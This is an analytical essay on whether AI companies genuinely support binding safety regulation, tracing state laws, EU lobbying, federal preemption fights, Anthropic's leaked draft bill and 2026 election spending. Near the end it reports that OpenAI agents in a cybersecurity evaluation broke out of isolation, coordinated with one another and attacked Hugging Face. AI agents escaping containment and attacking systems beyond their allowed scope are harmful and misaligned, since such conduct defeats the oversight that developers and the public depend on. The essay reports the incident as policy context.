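Many supporters of the bill thought it was modest from the start. On 7 August 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it didn't require developers to get a government agency's permission before training a model. The professors wrote this a week before the amendments, so by their standard the version that reached Newsom may have been too weak.

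Much of this disagreement is about the chance of passing a strict bill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strict bill was worth 100 to the public, and that the amended bill was worth 40 and had an even chance of becoming law. The amended bill's expected value would be 20, so campaigners should have preferred it unless the strict bill had more than a 20% chance of passing. Amodei thinks the strict bill's chance was close to zero.

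The veto supports him on this point, since a governor who rejected the bill even after legislators had given up several provisions would hardly have signed the stricter version. The opposition also went well beyond AI companies. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Newsom's own party, acknowledged the amendments but still found "substantial problems" with the bill. But the veto doesn't show that the bill would have become law if a large company had been neutral, because Newsom said he objected to its whole approach.

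Amodei also had a reason besides politics for wanting a milder bill. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He had concluded that transparency was the right approach at that stage. He now says Anthropic pursued the strongest law it could get, which is true only of the laws it thought wise at the time.

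### California's S.B. 53

Senator Scott Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, which began with whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. In July, after a working group convened by Newsom published its recommendations, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments requiring the largest AI companies to disclose their safety plans. The final law also requires them to report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

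Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53 in September 2025, before the final votes. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law adopted a limited version of this idea, which lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction only after the legislature had passed it.

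Legislators had weakened the bill by then. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), in the San Francisco Public Press, reported that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) described late amendments that reduced the number of employees protected. The law's main protections cover staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger while working on something else may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

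Amodei doesn't deny that legislators weakened the bill. He says Anthropic had worked on a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for S.B. 53. He says legislators then compromised so that at least one other large AI company, which he doesn't name, would be neutral or supportive. The successive texts prove that the bill became weaker, but they can't show whether Newsom would have signed a stronger one. Wiener's correspondence with the companies and the governor's office that summer would be better evidence.

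He also argues that S.B. 53 was only a start, and that it helped Anthropic promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Moses reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory independent verification, kill switches and auditors working inside AI companies. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and this attack may explain the order better than the experience of S.B. 53 does. California has also passed two laws on AI auditors. One creates a voluntary scheme and the other a register that starts in 2029, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

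If a company already does what a transparency law requires, its support for that law is weak evidence of how it would respond to a stricter law that made it change its conduct. Anthropic first published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google in May 2024. Suppose complying with a transparency law costs $10 million a year. A developer that already spends $9 million on the required work would pay only $1 million more, while a rival that has done nothing would pay the full $10 million. The first developer's support could well be genuine, because the law would cost it little and bind its rivals.

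OpenAI's opposition to S.B. 53 is informative for the same reason. The law's direct cost to the company was probably small, since it already published a framework. OpenAI may have feared, reasonably, that other states would add different rules or that a modest law would lead to stricter ones.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than S.B. 53. It banned large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Trade associations representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it.

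Anthropic was critical too. Jack Clark, a co-founder who led its policy work, thought some definitions were unclear and worried that smaller companies could face multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. Legislators could have addressed both concerns without removing the ban on unreasonably risky models, so his criticism doesn't show that Anthropic wanted the ban removed.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final law and asked Congress for a federal one.

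Amodei later listed the RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. This may be true of the final version, but the company had been much less enthusiastic about the stricter earlier version. Its support is therefore better evidence that it wanted transparency in 2025 than that it wanted the state to restrict releases.

### Illinois's S.B. 315

Illinois went further in 2026 by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own safety guidelines and made the disclosures the law requires, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. A developer with a vague plan may therefore pass more easily than one that promised many difficult tests. The audit can still expose broken promises, which California relies on state officials and whistleblowers to discover.

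Amodei says that Anthropic played a key part in passing what he considered the strongest state AI safety law in the country. By August 2026, OpenAI was recommending Illinois's law to other states. A year earlier it had resisted a weaker California bill that did not require audits, so it had come to accept more regulation than it once opposed. But it recommended the Illinois law while Massachusetts was considering a stricter one, and a company that was accommodating regulation without genuinely supporting it would also do this.

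### The Massachusetts proposal

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added AI safety rules to a bill on economic development. The text in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) gives large developers three main duties:

- Publish a report on their models' catastrophic risks and update it at least every 180 days. The report must also cover models used only inside the company if they are much more capable than any it has released.
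- Hire an auditor every year to check that the company follows its safety framework and the law's other disclosure rules.
- Hire an independent evaluator at least every 120 days to assess the models themselves, including their ability to automate AI research.

The evaluators would get access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted documents. They would have to say publicly whether they disagreed with the company's risk report. The company could pay them at market rates, but not according to their findings, and they couldn't depend financially on the company. An evaluator who wants to be hired again might still be lenient. The proposal tries to reduce this risk by letting the attorney general rate evaluators and arrange other funding.

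Anthropic called the Massachusetts AI safety bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", Ryan reported. OpenAI and Google opposed it. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* made the split widely known in September. Safety groups sided with Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

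OpenAI wrote to the negotiators on 18 and 19 August, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois, and later said that the federal government should handle independent assessments (Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026)). Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, compared Illinois's audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The company also warned that the evaluations would slow the release of models that could protect against cyberattacks. This seems overstated, because developers wouldn't have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and the state couldn't use the findings to halt development, but the evaluations would still take time from safety staff who also prepare releases.

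Google's objection is stronger. The company said that no testing standards exist yet, so companies couldn't be sure of the results or of whether they had complied. Under the Senate text, evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year from the law's effective date to publish standards for evaluators' qualifications. Developers might therefore have to hire evaluators before those standards were published. A later start date would solve most of this problem, and Google's response to that change would show whether timing was its main concern.

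*Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House passed its own version of the bill without any AI provisions. A conference committee has been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. As of 3 December, negotiators had not agreed, and the bill will lapse if they don't do so by the end of the session on 5 January.

Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts provisions is better evidence that it genuinely favors binding regulation than its endorsement of S.B. 53. Without these provisions, Massachusetts would probably have no AI safety law, so Anthropic had no stricter state bill to head off. Anthropic already publishes its own risk reports, but the law would give outsiders a regular right to contradict them in public. The provisions will also test Amodei's theory about S.B. 53, that a bill needs at least one large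 company besides Anthropic to be neutral in order to pass. If they become law while OpenAI and Google still oppose them, the theory will look too pessimistic, and the compromises he defended in California will be harder to justify.

### What businesses told the European Commission

A much larger sample of business opinion comes from Europe. From February to June 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission asked the public how the EU should regulate AI. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) analysed the replies in *AI regulation in the European Union*. They excluded submissions from private citizens, unidentified respondents and organisations outside the EU, which left 505 of the 1,216, including 201 from companies and business associations.

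Respondents rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination and threats to safety, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). They used the same scale for six possible legal requirements, including human oversight, record keeping and clear liability rules. The table gives the average ratings that the study's statistical model predicts for each group.

| Respondents | Concern about AI | Importance of binding requirements |
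|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted less demanding rules than everyone else, but they still rated the requirements well above the middle of the scale. Technology businesses averaged 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between business and other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, where companies probably had more to lose from strict rules.

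The ratings don't show that businesses preferred the AI Act to no law, because the Commission had already published its regulatory options and businesses could tick "important" without committing to anything. The written comments were less favorable. One technology association warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation".

The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT, and only about a quarter of the businesses worked in technology. Tallberg and colleagues are cautious about generalising beyond the organisations that replied. Their results are most useful as a baseline, showing that before strict rules for frontier models were under discussion, European businesses broadly accepted binding AI rules in principle but wanted them to be lighter than other groups did.

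### Lobbying over the AI Act

AI developers lobbied more actively once the EU AI Act could restrict their own products. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 language model was not a high-risk system in itself. Google and Microsoft also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that used general-purpose models for risky tasks, rather than on the companies that built them. OpenAI's position is compatible with Altman's 2023 call for licensing only if he wanted licences for models much more capable than GPT-3.

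European developers had more success with their own governments. In late 2023 France and Germany, home to Mistral and Aleph Alpha, resisted binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed that companies regulate themselves. The final EU AI Act kept binding rules for these models.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice explaining how developers could meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show they comply.

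| Developer | Response to the code |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed all of it |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Refused |

Signing the code is weak evidence that a company supports the Act, because the Act was already law and developers could choose only between the code and another way of complying. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta's refusal is stronger evidence of opposition, because Meta gave up an easier route to compliance and could expect closer attention from regulators. It said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks and objected to the others, especially on copyright, which fits Musk's earlier support for S.B. 1047.

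Mistral's decision to sign the code is weak evidence that it supported the Act's rules, because it was also trying to postpone them. On 3 July 2025, its chief executive joined the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, in asking the Commission to delay important parts of the Act for two years. They wanted the delay to cover the duties on general-purpose models too. About a week later, Mistral said it would sign the code.

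The Commission refused to pause the duties for general-purpose AI models, which took effect that August. In November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, by up to 16 months. Many companies wanted more time because the technical standards for those uses were late, so asking for a delay doesn't prove that a company wanted to defeat the law. A company that wanted only time to prepare should stop asking for delays once the standards are ready.

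### The six tests, company by company

Four developers have taken enough public positions for a rough comparison on the tests of genuine support.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Backed the Massachusetts proposal when the alternative was no state law | Recommended Illinois's law when Massachusetts proposed a stricter one | Signed the EU code after the Act had passed | Praised S.B. 53 after legislators had passed it |
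| Cost compared with rivals | Low for S.B. 53; higher for laws that could delay releases | Much the same as Anthropic's | Low for S.B. 53; other income cushions delays | Higher for duties that are hard to meet with open-weight models |
| Detail | Named the risks to test for and proposed a power to block releases | Pointed to an existing law | Raised specific objections about standards | Mostly objections |
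| Public and private positions | Amodei says they match; critics cite the leaked federal draft | Called for licensing while seeking lighter duties in Europe | Called for balanced regulation while seeking lighter duties in Europe | Open about its opposition |
| Spending | Pledged $20 million to a group backing pro-safety candidates | Its president funds the opposing side | Belongs to trade groups that fought the RAISE Act | Funds its own political committees |
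| Persistence | Asked for stricter rules after S.B. 53 passed | Accepts more than it did in 2025 | Few signs yet | Still resists the EU code |

The evidence of genuine support is strongest for Anthropic, especially on independent evaluation. There is weaker evidence that it would accept a law that could block its own releases. It proposed a power to block releases in June 2026, and Amodei said it was under no particular pressure to do so, but none of the state laws it helped pass includes one. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the company's leaked draft bill might even make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market.

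OpenAI's record fits accommodation fairly well, since it has tended to recommend a milder law, or a federal one, whenever a state proposed something new. But it would have written many of the same letters if it sincerely wanted one national standard. Legislators could tell which explanation is right by asking whether OpenAI would support a federal law that included the Massachusetts evaluations, conducted every 120 days with published findings, as it should if it wants only uniformity.

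## Federal law, preemption and political spending

Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all asked for national rules on AI, but they may want very different laws. One developer may want the strictest state duties to apply everywhere, so that it answers to one regulator and its rivals face the same duties. Another may want Congress to pass a mild law that overrides the strict state ones. Both will complain about a "patchwork" of state rules, so legislators can learn very little from that complaint about which kind of law a company wants.

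### Floors and ceilings

New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Suppose Congress set a national deadline of seven days. If the federal law were a floor, California's deadline would shorten to seven days and New York would keep its 72 hours. If it were a ceiling, seven days would replace both states' deadlines. A ceiling could still be stricter than both state laws if it set the deadline at 24 hours, though no state could then go further.

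A company's costs show why it might prefer one national law to another. Suppose a developer spends $12 million a year complying with three state laws, including $4 million on meeting the same duties in slightly different ways. A federal ceiling that kept every duty would cost it $8 million, saving $4 million. A ceiling that kept only half the duties would cost $4 million, saving $8 million. A company that only wants uniformity should accept the first ceiling, so one that insists on the second also wants weaker duties.

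A federal ceiling also lasts until Congress acts again, which can take years. That delay matters more for AI than for most products because a rule that suits this year's models may miss the main danger of next year's.

### The moratorium fights of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This was an extreme form of preemption, because Congress would not have set any rules of its own. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the ban to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him and then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

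The largest companies mostly worked through lobbyists. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the ten-year ban. Microsoft's own chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, criticised the idea of blocking state rules at about the same time. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House to give companies relief from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Google had asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models.

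Small companies had a better case for the ban. Start-up groups and Andreessen Horowitz, which calls start-ups "Little Tech", argued that a business with five employees can't keep up with the laws of 50 states. The ban would have covered state laws on things like hiring software and deepfakes as well as frontier models, and some of those laws apply to small companies. But Congress could have exempted small companies from state laws without also exempting Google and Meta.

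Dario Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times on 5 June 2025 and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. His opposition is some of the best evidence of what Anthropic wants. Republicans controlled Congress, preemption had a real chance of passing, and Anthropic would have been freed from state rules without having to give anything up. A company that was only going along with regulation should have welcomed preemption, or at least kept quiet.

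Republican leaders tried again that autumn by attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. Under the order (Federal Register, 2025), a Justice Department task force would challenge state laws on grounds such as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce, and the Commerce Department had 90 days to evaluate existing laws. The attorney general set up the task force on 9 January 2026. It had filed no lawsuits when JD Supra's *March 2026* (2026) appeared, partly because it was waiting for the Commerce Department to identify which laws to challenge. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so companies that wanted preemption still needed Congress or the courts.

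xAI went to court itself. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that makes developers describe their training data. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk, so the suit is compatible with xAI's acceptance of the safety chapter in the EU's code.

### The federal texts of 2026

Three proposals for a federal law appeared in June 2026. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June, and Anthropic published its framework on 10 June.

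The 269-page House draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that had already brought Trahan considerable criticism, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, also opposed preemption, calling it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July the sponsors introduced the frontier-safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

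| Text | Who checks developers | Power to block a model | Power to write further rules | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | Qualified independent evaluators, with government help in setting standards | Yes, with safeguards against misuse | Government could start lightly and tighten later | Preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework |
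| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | A federal evaluation before release, annual private audits and certified assessors | No | A federal centre would develop standards and methods | Overrides laws on the same frontier risks |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Annual private audits, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest developers | Yes, by order of the commerce secretary | Yes, with yearly reviews of some rules | Overrides laws on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
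| Senate draft (September) | Still in dispute | Yes, and a company could challenge the decision in court | No text published by mid-September | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft bill (leaked in October) | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | Only if a federal court agrees | No power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Much like FRONTIER, but also stops states from suspending a model |

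Anthropic's framework had the widest reach. According to Amodei, it would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold is 10^26. Based on the Epoch AI estimates cited earlier, the lower threshold would have covered about eighteen models in May 2026 and the higher one only three, without accounting for company revenue.

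The two texts also use revenue and spending differently to decide which developers are covered. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer counts as large only if it has both had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. The heaviest duties start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A laboratory that spent $3 billion a year and sold nothing would fall under Anthropic's framework but not under the House bill's duties on large developers. The House bill also lets officials raise these thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, officials would have to wait for Congress to lower the thresholds.

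The House bill is stricter in other ways. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's release, development or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and take effect without notice if the danger were too close to allow it. The secretary would need a written finding to make the order final, and the developer could ask for a quick hearing. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

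The bill's ordinary safety test for the very largest developers is much looser than its emergency powers suggest. Licensed verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the company's precautions. Under a literal reading, a model worth $100 billion to the public could pass with a 5% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, because the expected loss would be $50 billion.

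Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety group, gives its general view of the bill in the title *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would override. The same commentary notes that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee could be fired for reporting a danger to the government. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, notes that states would keep authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors.

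Under OpenAI's proposed "reverse federalism", Congress would copy the three state laws, add an evaluation by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and then preempt the states on the same risks. Khan (2026) argued in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the evaluation would be compulsory but its results close to advisory. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop a release. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so the check would be weakest when CAISI had the most work.

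Khan also warned that preemption could take effect before federal oversight was ready. Congress can preempt state laws with a sentence, whereas CAISI would need years to develop tests for dangers such as loss of control. In the meantime, developers could operate under neither the state laws nor a working federal system. OpenAI's blueprint says preemption should come with a comprehensive federal framework, and it rejects blanket protection from liability. A company that wanted only uniformity could address Khan's objection by agreeing that state laws would stay in force until CAISI had completed its first evaluations.

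The Senate talks involved Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, according to Stan, and the negotiators were still arguing over who should run the tests.

### The leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk above the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act, and the department would have to ask a federal court to block the model. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

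Safety advocates objected most strongly to four features, which Hashim described. The first was that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

The second objection concerned the court. A judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and so would have to weigh difficult technical evidence afresh. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order could harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

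The third was preemption. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would have overridden the main state laws on frontier AI and left laws on matters such as child safety in place. But it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that this would probably make a dangerous model harder to restrict than it is under existing law.

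Finally, under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what makes a model safe. Because the draft would also have preempted state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law preempting so many state rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

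The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in a few respects. Hashim praised its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. These would have required real work from Anthropic, so the draft wasn't simply an attempt to avoid regulation.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave the company's first response. He said it had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see what the June framework would look like as a bill. The draft left out some ideas that Anthropic was still working on. He said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would settle for.

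In December Amodei took responsibility for the draft and admitted that he had never read it. According to 凤凰网, he said Anthropic shouldn't have made the text look like a complete bill, and that the preemption wording was too broad. He described it as a quick attempt to help the offices that had asked. He said that if he had been making a serious push to pass a bill, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

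This is believable, especially as the draft omitted some of the company's own newer proposals. But the congressional offices that received the draft couldn't have known that Anthropic's chief executive hadn't read it. The draft is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's insistence that Anthropic has always lobbied for exactly what it has published. In June the company said Congress shouldn't preempt state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as its framework. Amodei's essay that month described private evaluators that the government would authorise and inspect. The October draft offered preemption with evaluators who authorised themselves.

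### Court review and the June withdrawal

Anthropic had recent reason to fear official discretion. On 12 June, two days after it proposed a power to block models, the Commerce Department used export controls to force it to withdraw its two most advanced ones. The company returned them to the market on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that such actions amount to licensing in practice. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

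Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". He quotes Mowshowitz's view that the company feared enforcement against itself more than a failure to enforce rules against everyone. The clause barring any other official from suspending a model fits this reading. That clause might have prevented the June order, depending on how judges read the draft alongside export-control law.

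Amodei defends court review on different grounds, arguing that an agency that must justify its decisions will be more rigorous than one that can block models at will. The June withdrawal supports only part of his case. It shows that officials with broad powers may act suddenly against one company, but he argued that such officials become too lenient, and the Commerce Department wasn't lenient with Anthropic.

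Whether officials should need a court's approval before blocking an AI model depends on which mistakes are worse. Suppose officials consider blocking 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. Acting alone, they stop 18 of the dangerous models but also 40 of the 80 safe ones. If they need a judge's approval, they stop 12 dangerous models and 8 safe ones. Requiring approval prevents 32 wrongful blocks but lets through 6 more dangerous models. It is better only if releasing a dangerous model does less than about 5.3 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one (32 ÷ 6). Someone who expects catastrophes to kill thousands of people will therefore prefer to let officials act alone.

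These numbers are invented, and Amodei would dispute them. If officials acting alone became lax and stopped only 10 of the dangerous models, the court would do better on both counts. But he offers no evidence from other industries that officials acting alone become lax. In June he held up the Federal Aviation Administration as an example to follow, and it can ground an aircraft by emergency order before a court hears the case.

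The June withdrawal doesn't explain the whole draft. Before the order came, his essay had asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, so that concern was sincere and wasn't new. But Congress could address it by requiring written reasons and a fast hearing after a model has been suspended, as the FRONTIER Act does. The Senate draft would also let a company go to court after the government had acted, whereas Anthropic's version would have left the model on sale while the judge considered the case. Fear of a hostile administration doesn't justify letting evaluators certify themselves, since licensed evaluators with fixed standards would make it harder for officials to invent a danger. The self-interest reading is therefore stronger for the evaluator provision than for the court provision.

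### The pacing essays

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments to help set the pace, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

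On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these ideas into five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with less and less human involvement. According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started developing a model or used one internally. The outside auditor would be a federal agency or a government-licensed organisation, so Amodei dropped the self-certified evaluators in the October draft. He also wanted the government to block models that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

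He also changed the company's offer on preemption. He wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed strongly on both points. The words "primarily" and "most areas" still leave room for some preemption, so the next bill text that Anthropic supports will matter more than the essay.

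Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. OpenAI said a few hours later that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. A delay costs money, so it is better evidence than an essay, but it costs less when a leading rival is waiting too. Neither company can be sure the other will wait next time, and the antitrust suit described earlier makes it risky for them to agree to wait.

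The essay pleased few people outside the company. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post in the conservative National Review, reported a chilly reception. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called it a step in the right direction but thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China isn't that long, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to seek one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. His support for binding regulation can therefore be genuine and still fall well short of what many safety campaigners want.

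### Money in the 2026 elections

Three networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 campaign. The table lists their early funding, based on filings and the donors' announcements.

| Network | Main donors and early funding | Candidates and races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $50 million in the second half of 2025, roughly half from Andreessen Horowitz and half from Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna; $125 million with pledges | Opposed Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in his run for Congress |
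| Public First Action | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Its allied committees backed Bores, Marsha Blackburn and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska |
| Meta's committees | About $65 million from Meta, including $20 million for California | State races, including in Texas and Illinois |

Leading the Future said it wanted a national framework in place of differing state laws. In November 2025, while the RAISE Act was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision, it chose Bores as its first target. The aim was to show other state legislators what might happen to them if they sponsored such a bill. Its advertisements mostly avoided AI and attacked his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, even though one of the committee's donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir. Its funders apparently didn't think voters would oppose Bores for regulating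 AI.

Anthropic's money went to the other side of the same contest, since one of Public First's allied committees spent about $450,000 supporting him. Public First also backed Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee and had helped to defeat the moratorium by withdrawing from the deal with Cruz. Public First Action is a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic announced its own gift. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helps to lead the group, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose criticism of the FRONTIER Act appeared above. His two roles don't make that criticism wrong, but they mean that legislators who hear from both groups can't treat them as independent sources.

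Meta concentrated its political spending on the states. Meta was the only funder of its committees, so the spending is good evidence of what Zuckerberg wants. Meta would have had less reason to spend tens of millions on state legislators if it had expected Congress to preempt state laws soon.

Brockman's donations came from his family, not from OpenAI, whose blueprint asked for compulsory audits and federal evaluations. A person can consistently want a federal law and pay to defeat the author of a state one. But Bores's law was one of three that OpenAI later asked Congress to copy. Bores was therefore an odd first candidate to oppose if Brockman, OpenAI's president, accepted the law's duties and objected only to different states imposing them.

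The $20 million gift was a small financial sacrifice for Anthropic, about 0.14% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue it reported that month. The company probably sacrificed more politically. Amodei says some government departments treated it with hostility partly because it was willing to fight for regulation. He also says the company put considerable resources into opposing several attempts at preemption, but mostly in private, so outsiders can't check this.

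Anthropic did roughly what the hypothetical company did in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, where paying to defeat preemption raised the probability of genuine support from 0.3 to 0.68. The October draft points the other way. Suppose an observer would expect such a draft from 20% of genuine supporters, through haste or compromise, and from 50% of other companies. The probability then falls to

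(0.68 × 0.2) / (0.68 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.5) = 0.136 / 0.296 ≈ 0.46.

Someone who accepts Amodei's explanation that the document was rushed would put the two percentages closer together and lower the estimate less. Even with these harsher figures, Anthropic is still more likely to be a genuine supporter than it was in the initial estimate.

### Before and after the summer

Some company positions came before the summer's incidents, though they look like reactions to them. In early June, OpenAI asked for compulsory federal evaluations and Anthropic asked for a blocking power. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700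 had joined the attack.

Within days of the break-in, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, used it to argue for the FRONTIER Act. When she and her colleagues introduced the bill, she cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The incident may have won the bill some votes, but it can't explain why the sponsors wrote it, because they had published their draft in June.

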